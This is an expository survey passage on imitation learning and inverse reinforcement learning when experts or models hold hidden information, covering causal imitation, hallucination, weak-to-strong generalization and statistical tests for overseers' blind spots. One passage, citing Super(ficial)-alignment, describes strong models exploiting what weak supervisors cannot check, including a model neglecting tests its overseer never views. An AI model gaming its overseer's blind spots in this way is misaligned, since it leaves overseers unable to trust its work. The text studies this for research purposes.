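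*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) extended the condition to several decisions in a row. It starts with a single decision by a driver who hears car horns, copied by a car that has cameras but no microphone. In the paper's numerical example, the surrounding traffic completely determines whether a horn sounds, so a car that can see in every direction can work out when the driver would have heard one and match her perfect score, while a car without side cameras scores 0.5.

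In a sequence of decisions, a later action may depend on an earlier one having been right. Kumor and colleagues construct a case in which the expert's first action matches a hidden fact and her second works only in combination with the first. An imitator that has to guess the first action scores 0.5, even though the case passes a standard test for sequences of decisions. The reverse can also happen, when a good second action makes the first one irrelevant. Kumor and colleagues therefore check the last action first and work backwards, assuming at each step that the imitator will take all the later actions.

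These results depend on the diagram being correct, and someone has to know that drivers watch tail lights before they can draw that in. The next section covers tests for variables that nobody thought to include.

### Finding out during the task

A model that starts without the expert's information can sometimes infer it from the results of its own actions. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes a game with five levers, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which lever is correct and usually pulls it. After each pull, the player sees a plus or a minus indicating whether the lever was correct, but this feedback is sometimes wrong. A learner that remembers its pulls and their results should be able to find the correct lever and then play like the expert.

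Cloning often fails at this because it treats the learner's own past actions as if the expert had chosen them. Let $h$ be the history so far. The correct probability of each context is

$$P(c \mid h) \propto P(c) \prod_i P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, c),$$

which uses only the results of the actions. A cloned policy in effect multiplies each term by $\pi_E(a_i \mid s_i, c)$, the probability that the expert would have taken that action. This is right for the recordings, where the expert's choice of lever is a strong clue, but wrong once the learner is choosing.

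Say the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and the feedback is right 70% of the time. The learner pulls lever 1 at random and gets a minus. By the correct formula, the probability that lever 1 is the right one falls from 20% to $0.3/(0.3 + 4 \times 0.7)$, or about 10%. With the expert's probabilities included, it rises to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 4 \times 0.025 \times 0.7} \approx 79\%.$$

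The learner will probably pull lever 1 again, and another minus will raise the figure further. Swamy and colleagues found settings in which such a learner was right only one time in five after 2,000 pulls, no better than chance. Small changes in the noise determined whether it failed. The learner that used the correct formula matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

They then tested the same idea on simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known only to the expert. In the HalfCheetah task, the learner saw only whether it was going too fast or too slowly. Giving the clone five steps of history lowered its score. History did not lower the score under DAgger, a method that lets the model act and then asks the expert what she would have done in the situations the model reached. This comparison used only four training runs per method, but it agrees with the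 copycat results described earlier.

Swamy and colleagues prove that such methods can match the expert's average performance over a long enough episode if the history eventually reveals the context and early mistakes are recoverable. Pulling the wrong lever wastes only one turn, but a mistake with the tiger is not recoverable.

DAgger would also fail to teach the model to look first in the two-door game. An expert who can see the prize always answers "open the left door" or "open the right door", never "look first". This problem doesn't arise with the levers, because pulling one both performs the task and gathers information.

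### Restoring exploration

Vuorio and colleagues address the harder case, where the model needs an action that nobody has demonstrated. Inferring the overseer's goals does not solve this by itself, because many reward functions explain her behaviour equally well. Some penalise every state she never entered, including those where the model would listen for the tiger.

The method has three steps. First, it infers a probability distribution over reward functions from the demonstrations, taking into account that the expert knew the context. For example, she may take a toll road because the free one is usually closed, and anyone who ignores the closures will conclude that she likes the toll road. Second, a person names the exploratory states and supplies a prior for their reward, written as $k\, r_{\max}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward available. Third, a policy learns in a simulator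 to maximise expected reward over all possible contexts, updating their probabilities as it goes.

The value of $k$ matters because information is rarely perfect. In the tiger experiment, listening gave the right answer 85% of the time. After one sound, opening the other door is still worth $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$ on average. Two sounds that agree raise the probability to about 97% and the value to about 6.7. An agent that is penalized too heavily for listening therefore opens a door too soon. At $k = 1$, listening is worth as much as finding the treasure, and Vuorio and colleagues found that the agent never stopped listening. Below that, agents with a higher $k$ listened more and found more treasure. In a larger maze, intermediate values of $k$ performed nearly as well as a hand-written reward, while the policy without the prior began by choosing a door at random.

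The method works, but someone has to supply prior information about the cost of exploring. Vuorio and colleagues say that the problem would be unsolvable without it, since the demonstrations do not show what is safe to try. Their experiments also assumed that the exploratory states were known and used the true formula for updating the contexts. That is a lot to know about a real orchard, although it is probably easier to specify that turning fruit round takes little effort and does no harm than to write down a full reward function.

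### Noise that the expert could not see either

All of this takes the recorded action to be the one the overseer chose. In the airline example from the first section, it isn't: the price includes operating costs that the pricing expert did not know. Shao and colleagues write the recorded action as

$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u_t) + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $u_t$ is what the expert sees and the model does not, such as the season, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise hidden from both. A clone that uses the history $h_t$ learns

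$$\mathbb{E}[a_t \mid h_t] = \mathbb{E}[\pi_E(s_t, u_t) \mid h_t] + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_t \mid h_t].$$

The first term is again the averaged policy, now made more precise by whatever the history reveals about the season. The second term is an error that would remain even with unlimited data. This happens because operating costs affect both recent profits and the price, so the history helps to predict those costs.

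The remedy relies on old history. If costs $k$ or more steps apart are unrelated, history up to step $t-k$ says nothing about today's costs, but it still helps to predict today's situation. Economists call a variable with these properties an *instrument*. Shao and colleagues look for a policy $\pi_h$ whose errors cannot be predicted from the instrument:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0.$$

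On the simulated ticket task, cloning scored close to a random policy with or without history. A method that dealt only with the noise did better, and the new method, which also uses history to infer the season, did best. However, the new method needs a value for $k$, which usually cannot be checked against data. The scores below come from a test in which the true value of $k$ was 10. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and a score of 1 matches the expert without noise.

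| Assumed $k$ | HalfCheetah | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Choosing a large $k$ to be safe has a drawback too, because older history is less informative about the present. The method also assumes that the noise is simply added to the action, and Shao and colleagues warn that this assumption often fails in healthcare. Even when every assumption holds, the method still targets an averaged policy, so it would not learn to look behind a door.

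### Answers written by someone who knew

People who write example replies for a chatbot are in the same position as the overseer at the doors. If the question is when a small museum opened, the writer knows the date or looks it up, then writes "1932". If the model has no information about the museum, the date is hidden context. The model gets the lowest loss by naming a year, with probabilities that match how often each year appears in answers to similar questions. It can copy the confident tone exactly, because that requires no knowledge of museums. The data doesn't include "I don't know" or "let me check" because the writer already has the date when writing the reply, just as the overseer at the doors didn't need to look. Researchers call a confident false statement of this kind a *hallucination*.

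Two studies from 2024 tested this. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues first checked which facts Google's PaLM 2-M model already knew, then fine-tuned it on mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about things it had known before. Stopping the training early, or removing the unknown facts, largely prevented these errors. The averaged policy predicts guesses about museums the model has never heard of, but not errors about things it already knew. One explanation is that the model learned a general habit of answering without consulting what it knows.

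Kang, Wallace and colleagues tested the averaging more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. As questions became less familiar, a fine-tuned model's answers moved towards a default that depended on the answers attached to unfamiliar training examples. When the researchers changed those answers to "I don't know", the model's answers moved towards that instead. To make this change, a developer has to find out which questions are unfamiliar to the model, which the person writing the answers cannot tell from her own knowledge.

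In the 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that some errors arise in pretraining, before anyone writes a demonstration. A model has no pattern from which to infer a birthday that appears only once in the pretraining text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, they predict that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong just after pretraining.

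They blame tests for the persistence of the problem. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score. Suppose a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points instead. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then pays only if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, if } p > t.$$

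OpenAI's own figures for a test of short factual questions show why the scoring matters. Its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never declined. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the rest, so it ranks below o4-mini if only accuracy is scored.

A third cause is how a model judges its own knowledge. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a mechanism that makes the model decline to answer by default. Familiar names switch this mechanism off, so when the model recognized a name but didn't know the particular fact, it could invent an answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a well-known one that he did not write. A few honest "I don't know" replies about obscure museums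 might do little to prevent such errors about famous people.

### When the model knows more

On the evening when the release page hid the failed refund test, the model had the full log and the engineer did not. Her action depends on her observation, $o$, so a clone that sees the whole state $s$ learns

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_o P(o \mid s)\, \pi_E(a \mid o).$$

This has the same form as the averaged policy, but the extra information now makes the copy more faithful to her mistakes. If the log and the configuration rules determine what the page shows, the lowest loss goes to a model that works out what she would have seen and acts on that. (A later section discusses the language-model version, the human simulator.)

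Suppose 1,000 versions failed the refund test. The page showed 950 of the failures, and she held those versions. It hid the other 50, and she approved them. A model that can read the test results but doesn't understand the configuration rules sees 1,000 similar failures, 95% of them held. If it takes the most likely action, it holds all 1,000 and does better than she did. A model that also understands the rules can identify the 50 and approve them, as she did. Its loss on these versions is close to zero, compared with about 0.20 for the first model, so training favours the second model.

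If she instead clicks the wrong button by accident on a random 5% of evenings, nothing in the input predicts which ones, so the most likely action is still the one she intended. A clone that takes the most likely action can therefore remove errors that are rare among cases it cannot tell apart, but it repeats errors that it can predict.

### Students that outperform their teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this situation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with a small language model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured how much of the difference between the two models the larger one recovered:

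$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}.$$

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 70%, and the strong model trained on correct labels scores 80%, then training on the weak model's labels recovers half the gap between 60% and 80%.

The larger models usually outperformed their teachers. On a set of language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model came close to the performance of GPT-3.5. This required an extra term in the loss that let the student keep its confident answers when they disagreed with the labels. Plain training did less well. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, it recovered only about 10% of the gap between the teacher's performance and that of the larger model trained on correct labels.

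Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their teacher's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, unlike in the release example, where a larger student copies those mistakes more accurately. This is probably because a large pretrained model already represents something close to the right answer, which a little training can bring out, while the teacher's particular mistakes take longer to learn. Longer training often made the students worse.

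*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the effect in a setting simple enough for proofs. The teacher and student are small networks in which only the last layer is trained, so the effect does not depend on anything special about GPT-4. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues show that stopping training early makes the effect possible, and they prove limits on how far the student can outperform the teacher.

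The training examples matter too. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, trace the gains to examples that contain both an easy pattern the teacher can use and a harder one that only the student can use. The teacher labels such an example correctly using the easy pattern, and the student learns from that label what the harder pattern means. For releases, these would be versions where the page shows red and the log contains a detailed error message. The student could later recognise the same message when the page is green. If the engineer's page never showed refund failures, the student would have no such examples of them to learn from.

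Burns and colleagues acknowledged the main weakness of the comparison. Pretraining text contains many human errors and few of GPT-2's, so a future model may find a person's mistakes much easier to predict than GPT-4 found its teacher's. The student in these experiments also saw the same text as the teacher but understood it better. By contrast, a model that can read the configuration rules has direct evidence of what the engineer could and couldn't see.

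In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied training with two conflicting goals, such as being helpful and being harmless. Strong models gave up some performance on one goal to score better on the other, and did so in cases that they understood and their weak teachers did not. The effect grew with the difference in ability, and putting a medium-sized model between the weak and strong models helped only somewhat. If the company also rewarded its model for releasing quickly, the model would lose least by neglecting the tests that the engineer's page skips, because she would never mark it down for them.

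## Testing the data for hidden information and for blind spots

To correct for the gaps in the engineer's view, a company has to find them first. There may be no record that her page skips some tests, or that a colleague sometimes gives her news over lunch. The company can use several statistical tests to look for such gaps in the dataset before it fits a model of her goals, but each relies on an assumption that the dataset cannot confirm.

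The easiest check is to count versions that have identical records but got different decisions. In these cases, the engineer either used information missing from the record or was inconsistent, but the count doesn't show which.

### Decisions that look like mistakes

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a medical example. Treatment A is better for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is better for everyone else. The doctors know each patient's blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the dataset omits blood pressure. In the data, the patients therefore all look alike, yet a quarter of them got treatment A.

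Standard IRL fits a single reward function to all these decisions. By the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, a 75% share for B means B is worth $\ln(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.1$ more than A. An analyst would conclude that B is better for everyone and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes, although the doctors made none.

The data could mean either that the doctors chose badly or that they used information missing from the record. Benac and colleagues assume the doctors chose well, and ask how much information would have to be missing for the decisions to look optimal.

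Their method gives each episode $n$, such as one patient's stay in hospital, a *latent factor* $z_n$. This is a set of numbers that stands for whatever the record lacks about that episode. The method looks for the smallest factors that make the actions fit:

$$\min_{z,\,\theta} \sum_n \lVert z_n \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{n,t} d\big(a_{nt},\, \pi^*_\theta(x_{nt}, z_n)\big) \le \zeta.$$

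Here $x_{nt}$ is the recorded situation at step $t$, $\pi^*_\theta$ is the optimal policy for a reward function with parameters $\theta$, $d$ measures the mismatch with the doctor's action, and $\zeta$ is the total mismatch the analyst will accept. Without a penalty on size, $z_n$ could list every action in the episode, which would fit the data perfectly without explaining any of the doctor's choices.

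The size also needs fixed units. If the reward contained a product such as $\phi z_n$, the computer could double $\phi$ and halve $z_n$ without changing any prediction. Benac and colleagues avoid this by making the latent factor a direct addition to the reward:

$$r(x, a, z_n) = \bar r_\theta(x, a) + \sum_k \kappa(x, \mu_k)\, z_{n,k,a}.$$

All episodes share the base reward $\bar r_\theta$. Each $\mu_k$ is a reference point among the recorded situations, and $\kappa$ is 1 at that point and falls towards 0 further away. The number $z_{n,k,a}$ is a bonus or penalty for taking action $a$ near $\mu_k$ in episode $n$.

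Phase 1 of training sets every $z_n$ to zero and uses ordinary IRL to find the base reward. Phase 2 freezes that reward and fits the latent factors, with a penalty on their size. A second penalty keeps the policy for $z_n = 0$ close to its phase 1 version, so any improvement in fit has to come from the latent factors.

In the blood-pressure example, phase 1 gives B an advantage of 1.1. Suppose the analyst wants the model to give each patient's actual treatment a probability of 95%, which requires an advantage of $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$. Patients who got A then need a shift of about 4.0 in A's favour, and patients who got B need a further 1.8 in B's favour. The average size of these shifts is $0.25 \times 4.0 + 0.75 \times 1.8 \approx 2.4$, and it grows if the analyst demands a closer fit. Because this average is an amount of reward, the analyst can't tell from it how many variables are missing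 or that the missing one was blood pressure.

Benac and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of data. In the navigation tasks, a simulated agent turned left or right at one or two places, depending on a fact hidden from the analyst. The cancer simulator involved 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy. The intensive-care data came from MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital stays, and recorded how clinicians treated low blood pressure. The table gives the percentage of expert actions that each method matched. For navigation, it counts only the places where the agent had to choose.

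| Data | Available to the analyst | Standard IRL | With latent factors | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one choice | Position | 67.9 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two choices, one hidden fact | Position | 59.6 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two choices, two hidden facts | Position | 59.4 | 97.1 | 2.7 |
| Cancer | All but one variable | 93.7 | 97.7 | 0.54 |
| Cancer | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7 | 97.2 | 0.91 |
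| Cancer | Time only | 87.9 | 96.3 | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63.2 | 89.4 | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2 | 90.7 | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8 | 90.2 | 13.66 |

As expected, the sizes grew when the researchers hid more useful information and hardly changed when they added weak predictors to the intensive-care data. In the navigation tasks, the bonuses and penalties also appeared near the places where the agent had to choose.

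The remaining 5.63 for intensive care is harder to interpret. Clinicians may have used bedside impressions that nobody recorded, but they may also have had different habits or made errors. The method assumes near-optimal experts, so it counts all of this as missing information. The better match doesn't rule out habits or errors, because with 30 reference points and four possible treatments, each hospital stay had 120 adjustable numbers, which the computer fitted to that stay's own actions. Accuracy would probably have risen even if some decisions had been erratic.

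Reading the original files can reveal information missing from the data. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined a sample of decisions by judges in Harris County, Texas, that the structured data could not explain. Every decision in the sample involved a data error, charges from outside the county that the dataset lacked, or details that the judge mentioned but the structured data left out. This supports suspecting the record first. Still, a detail in the file may not be what persuaded the judge, and ordinary decisions probably involve unrecorded details too.

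### Swapping the expert's predictions

If the analyst knows how each case turned out, she can test whether the expert's extra information was useful. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, start from the hypothesis that it was not. Let $X$ be the recorded inputs, $\hat Y$ the expert's prediction and $Y$ the outcome. The hypothesis is

$$Y \perp \hat Y \mid X,$$

which means that, among cases with the same record, the expert's prediction is unrelated to the outcome. The test works as follows.

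1. Pair up cases whose records are identical or nearly so.
2. Toss a coin for each pair, and on heads swap the expert's two predictions.
3. Count the errors in the resulting artificial dataset, and repeat the process many times.
4. Find the share of artificial datasets with fewer errors than the real one, settling ties at random. This share is the p-value.

Swapping doesn't change the number of errors on average if the expert used nothing beyond the record. If she could tell the two cases in a pair apart, swapping tends to add errors, and few artificial datasets will be more accurate than the real one.

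Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The inputs were nine facts about each patient, including pulse and haemoglobin, that are used to calculate the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard measure of risk. They treated a decision to admit a patient as a prediction of a bad outcome, meaning urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home.

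Judged on accuracy alone, the doctors looked replaceable. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had a bad outcome, and were right 55% of the time. Admitting only patients who scored above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. (It would also have sent home 27% of the patients who had a bad outcome, whereas the doctors sent home about 1%.)

The researchers then formed 500 pairs of patients, with the two patients in each pair identical on all nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair changes the number of errors only if the two patients had different outcomes and the doctors treated them differently, which was true of 23 pairs. Swapping would have added errors in 21 of these pairs and removed them in two (p < 0.001).

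With only 100 pairs, the split was five to one. Under the hypothesis, each of those six pairs is like a coin toss. The chance of six out of six is 1/64 and of exactly five is 6/64, so counting ties as half gives $(1 + 3)/64 \approx 0.06$. The researchers' simulation gave 0.061. A small dataset can therefore miss real expertise.

The doctors evidently knew something useful that was not among the nine facts. They may have asked whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which the score does not include. But admission can also affect the outcome, since a patient already in hospital may be more likely to get urgent treatment than one at home with the same bleeding. This problem is smaller at these hospitals because a different specialist usually decided on such treatment, and because the researchers counted readmissions. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not account for decisions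 that affect outcomes.

The swap test does not detect information that affects a decision without helping to predict the outcome. Alur and colleagues cite a study in which judges gave young offenders longer sentences after unexpected losses by Louisiana State University's football team. Benac and colleagues' method would count the football results as missing information, because they help to explain the sentences, but the swap test would not. A company deciding whether its model needs the engineer's extra information should prefer the swap test, because it has no reason to give the model information that does not help to predict the outcome.

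The swap test also needs close matches. If the paired cases are similar but not identical, the test assumes that the expert treats similar cases in similar ways. A release with hundreds of test results may have no close match, and Alur and colleagues say their procedure does not scale naturally to records with many variables.

### Neglected information

An overseer may also neglect something that is in the record. This is hard to show because she is entitled to her own priorities and may have had private information that justified her choice. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, devised a test that allows for both.

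His main example is a judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Let $p$ be the probability that the defendant would fail to appear in court. The judge attaches a cost $c_F$ to releasing somebody who fails to appear, and $c_D$ to detaining somebody who would have appeared. Release is the better choice if

$$p\,c_F < (1-p)\,c_D, \quad\text{that is, if } p < t = \frac{c_D}{c_F + c_D}.$$

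A lenient judge has a higher threshold $t$ than a strict one. Whatever the judge learned in the courtroom, and however lenient she is, everyone she releases should have a risk of at most $t$, and everyone she detains a risk of at least $t$. The same must hold for averages. For any two groups $g$ and $h$ to which she applies the same threshold,

$$P(\text{fail} \mid \text{released}, g) \;\le\; t \;\le\; P(\text{fail} \mid \text{detained}, h).$$

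Suppose 45% of the defendants a judge releases from one group fail to appear, while at most 30% of those she detains from another group would have done so. If she applied a single risk threshold to both groups, it would have to be at least 45% to explain the releases and at most 30% to explain the detentions, which is impossible. She has therefore ranked the defendants wrongly, and neither leniency nor private information can explain the error.

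Estimating the 30% takes some work, because nobody observes what detained defendants would have done. Released defendants are a poor guide to this. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judicial decisions, points out that when judges detain people partly because of unrecorded information, the detained and released groups are not comparable. Rambachan uses the fact that New York courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges face similar defendants.

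Suppose a more lenient judge releases 95% of a low-risk group, and 5% of the whole group are released and fail to appear. She detains the other 5%, so at most 10% of the group would fail to appear if everyone were released. The first judge releases 80% of the same kind of group, and 4% of the group are released and fail to appear. The 20% that the first judge detains can therefore include at most the other 6%, so their failure rate if released would be at most $6/20 = 30\%$.

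Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013, who heard 243,118 cases in the sample. The researchers trained a model on other judges' cases to predict each defendant's risk, and sorted defendants into ten bands.

After the researchers corrected for running many tests, between 20% and 32% of the judges (five to eight people) failed, depending on whether race, age or the seriousness of the charge was allowed to affect a judge's threshold. In every case the largest violation involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest bands, and no judge failed on the middle bands alone. The judges who failed underreacted to risk, treating defendants at the two extremes as more alike than they were. When the researchers counted rearrest as well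 as failure to appear, at least 64% of the judges failed.

These percentages are lower bounds on the share of judges who make such mistakes, because a judge passes the test if any private information and any allowed preferences could justify her decisions, even if she had no such information. The 25 judges were the busiest in the sample, and New York changed its bail rules in 2019, so the percentages may not apply to its courts today.

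The test depends on which characteristics can affect the threshold. If all of them can, each group has its own threshold, so there is nothing to compare and almost any set of decisions passes. A judge can also fail the test without misjudging anyone's risk, if an unrecorded circumstance affects both the defendant's risk and her threshold. For example, she might learn that a defendant is the only carer for small children, which could make him more likely to miss a hearing and also make her more reluctant to detain him. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore describe their result as a test of both the judges' predictions and the researchers' assumption about preferences.

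A company with only one engineer can't compare her with a more lenient colleague, but it can use a test environment to run the versions she held back and find out how many were sound. No similar test is possible for a detained defendant.

### Separating blind spots from slips

If a judge fails Rambachan's test, her decisions don't fit the defendants' risks, but the test doesn't show whether she overlooked a fact or misunderstood it. In *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021) try to find which features a person cannot see. Their *generative error model* describes each action in four steps.

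1. A list $b$ of zeros and ones marks the features that are blind spots for this person.
2. She sees the true state with those features removed.
3. She fills in the gaps with assumptions, giving an imagined state $s'$.
4. She takes the best action for $s'$ with probability $1-\eta$, and a random action with probability $\eta$.

The noise level $\eta$ covers slips and carelessness. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination of blind spots and noise, given the demonstrations $D$:

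$$P(b, \eta \mid D) \propto P(b)\,P(\eta) \prod_i \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s_i, b)\; \pi^*(a_i \mid s', \eta).$$

The model distinguishes blind spots from slips by where the errors occur, since a blind spot causes errors in the same kind of situation each time, while slips can occur anywhere. Suppose the engineer accidentally approves 5% of versions with ordinary failures, and then approves one in which only the refund test failed. The chance of this approval is 5% if she can see refund results and 95% if she cannot. The approval is therefore 19 times as likely if she has the blind spot, so an analyst who began with a 5% suspicion of one should now put it at 50%. A second such approval raises it to 95%.

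Ramakrishnan and colleagues first tried the model on a simulated agent whose task was to collect green objects and avoid red ones. The agent could not see colour, treated every object as green, and acted at random 10% of the time. After 100 observations, the model assigned a probability of 70% to the correct conclusion that colour was the only blind spot. It was worse at estimating the rate of random actions, for which its most probable value was 40%.

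They then asked people to memorise three recipes and prepare 25 dishes in a mock kitchen where salt and sugar were indistinguishable. About 24% of the 2,420 recorded actions were errors, 7% from confusing salt with sugar and 17% from other causes. The model had to infer which of 14 ingredient locations each person could not identify, assuming there were at most three. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for a random guess among the 470 possible answers. It also inferred that people most often took the salt for sugar.

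This is far better than chance, but the most likely answer was still wrong for most people, in an experiment where the researchers had planted the blind spot. Allowing for noise was essential. When the researchers fixed $\eta$ at 1%, the model wrongly attributed ordinary slips to additional blind spots.

The model has no separate category for systematic errors of policy. A cook who wrongly remembers that a soup needs pepper will make the same mistake every time, even though she can see the pepper. Ramakrishnan and colleagues count a mistaken understanding of the task as noise, along with carelessness and lack of practice, and they acknowledge that very noisy data may fit several explanations. They also assume that the observer knows the complete state of the world and the best action in it. That is reasonable for a recipe, but in the engineer's case the company would already have to know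 which versions she should have approved.

### Finding the model's blind spots

The same group had earlier studied the reverse problem, in which the person has more information than the machine. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) used human feedback to find situations that an agent cannot properly distinguish. For example, a car trained in a simulator without ambulances cannot distinguish a real street with an ambulance from any other street, so it drives on when it should pull over.

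One unacceptable action is enough to mark a situation as a blind spot, but a hundred acceptable ones do not rule one out, because the car may have driven on that kind of street a hundred times without encountering an ambulance. Demonstrations are less reliable evidence than corrections. If the human driver changes lanes and the car would not have, both choices may be fine, but a driver who grabs the wheel has judged the car's action unacceptable.

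Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimate how noisy these labels are, then train a classifier to predict blind spots in unlabelled situations. This can work only if the missing feature is related to something the agent sees. A car with no concept of an ambulance may still detect a large white vehicle and can then ask for help. In two simulated games, the classifier predicted blind spots better than simpler methods. Demonstrations sometimes left gaps in the data because the expert never entered the situations where the agent would have made its worst mistakes.

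A disagreement between the engineer and a model could come from a blind spot on either side. The 2018 method assumes that the human has all the relevant information, and the 2021 method assumes that the observer does. Neither assumption holds if the engineer has heard something from a colleague that the model doesn't know, and the model has read a log that the engineer hasn't.

### Fifty approvals, four tests

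The release dataset from the previous section shows which cases the tests for the overseer can and cannot tell apart. The refund test failed in 1,000 versions. The engineer held back 950 of them and released the 50 whose failures her page didn't show. Suppose each version's record contains all its test results but not what the page displayed, and the 1,000 records look alike.

Benac and colleagues' method would correctly find that something unrecorded distinguishes the 50 from the 950. Because it assumes she acted well, it would treat the approvals as justified. It would give the same result if a colleague had told her that those 50 failures were false alarms.

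The swap test can distinguish these two explanations if the company later finds out whether refunds worked. If the colleague was right, refunds worked in the 50 versions and not in the others, so swapping an approval with a hold adds two errors every time. If the page hid real failures, refunds were broken in all 1,000 versions, and swapping doesn't change the number of errors. But swapping would also make no difference if she had picked the 50 at random.

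Rambachan's test would compare the 50 faulty releases the overseer approved with versions she held for other reasons. If, say, only 20% of the versions she held for slow loading had a serious fault, she ranked the releases wrongly, because all 50 that she approved had one. This assumes she considers every serious fault equally bad. If she minds broken refunds less than other faults, she may have intended this ranking.

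The generative error model would probably miss the blind spot. Somebody who never saw refund results would have approved nearly all 1,000 versions, but she approved only 5%, which looks like occasional carelessness. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest letting blind spots depend on the situation, which would help here if the record also included the configuration rules.

The 950 holds are the only evidence that she cares about refunds. Without them, none of the four tests could distinguish an engineer who did not know about the failures from one who did not care.

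## Inferring goals from actions

An analyst can use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to estimate how much weight the engineer gives to refunds. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a family of reward functions $r_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for unknown numbers such as the cost of a broken refund.
2. Choose a *behavioural model*, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy.
3. For each candidate $\theta$, compute the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the recorded actions under that policy.
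4. Keep the $\theta$ with the highest likelihood, or use Bayes' rule to update a probability for every $\theta$.

The most common behavioural models, according to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and a close relative of it called maximum causal entropy. The first section gave the Boltzmann formula for a choice between whole options. For single actions it reads

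$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a'))},$$

where $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ plus the best return the person can expect afterwards.

Suppose an on-time release is worth 1 to the engineer, broken refunds subtract $w$, and holding is worth 0. If refunds are broken and $\beta = 1$, she holds with probability $1/(1+e^{1-w})$, which is 27% if $w = 0$ and 88% if $w = 3$. One hold therefore multiplies the odds of $w=3$ against $w=0$ by about 3.3, and one approval divides them by about 6. For the full record of 950 holds and 50 approvals, the likelihood is highest at $w = 1 + \ln 19 \approx 3.9$, where the formula gives a 95% chance of holding.

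This estimate counts the 50 approvals as decisions to release broken refunds. If the analyst removes them because the page hid the failures, only holds remain, and the likelihood keeps rising as $w$ grows. The analyst can then infer that $w$ is large, but needs a prior to estimate its value. The estimate also depends on $\beta$, and with $\beta = 2$ the full record gives $w \approx 2.5$.

When actions have later consequences, computing $Q_\theta$ means solving a planning problem, and the analyst has to solve it again for each new $\theta$. IRL therefore takes much more computation than cloning.

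### The economists' version

Economists, who treat apparent randomness as missing information, reach the Boltzmann formula by a different route. In their *dynamic discrete choice* models, the engineer picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is the part of the action's value hidden from the analyst. Rawat and Rust derive her choice probabilities on the assumption that these hidden parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with scale $\sigma$. The difference between two such variables follows a logistic curve, so

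$$P(\text{approve} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-[Q(s,\text{approve}) - Q(s,\text{hold})]/\sigma\big)}.$$

This is the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1/\sigma$.

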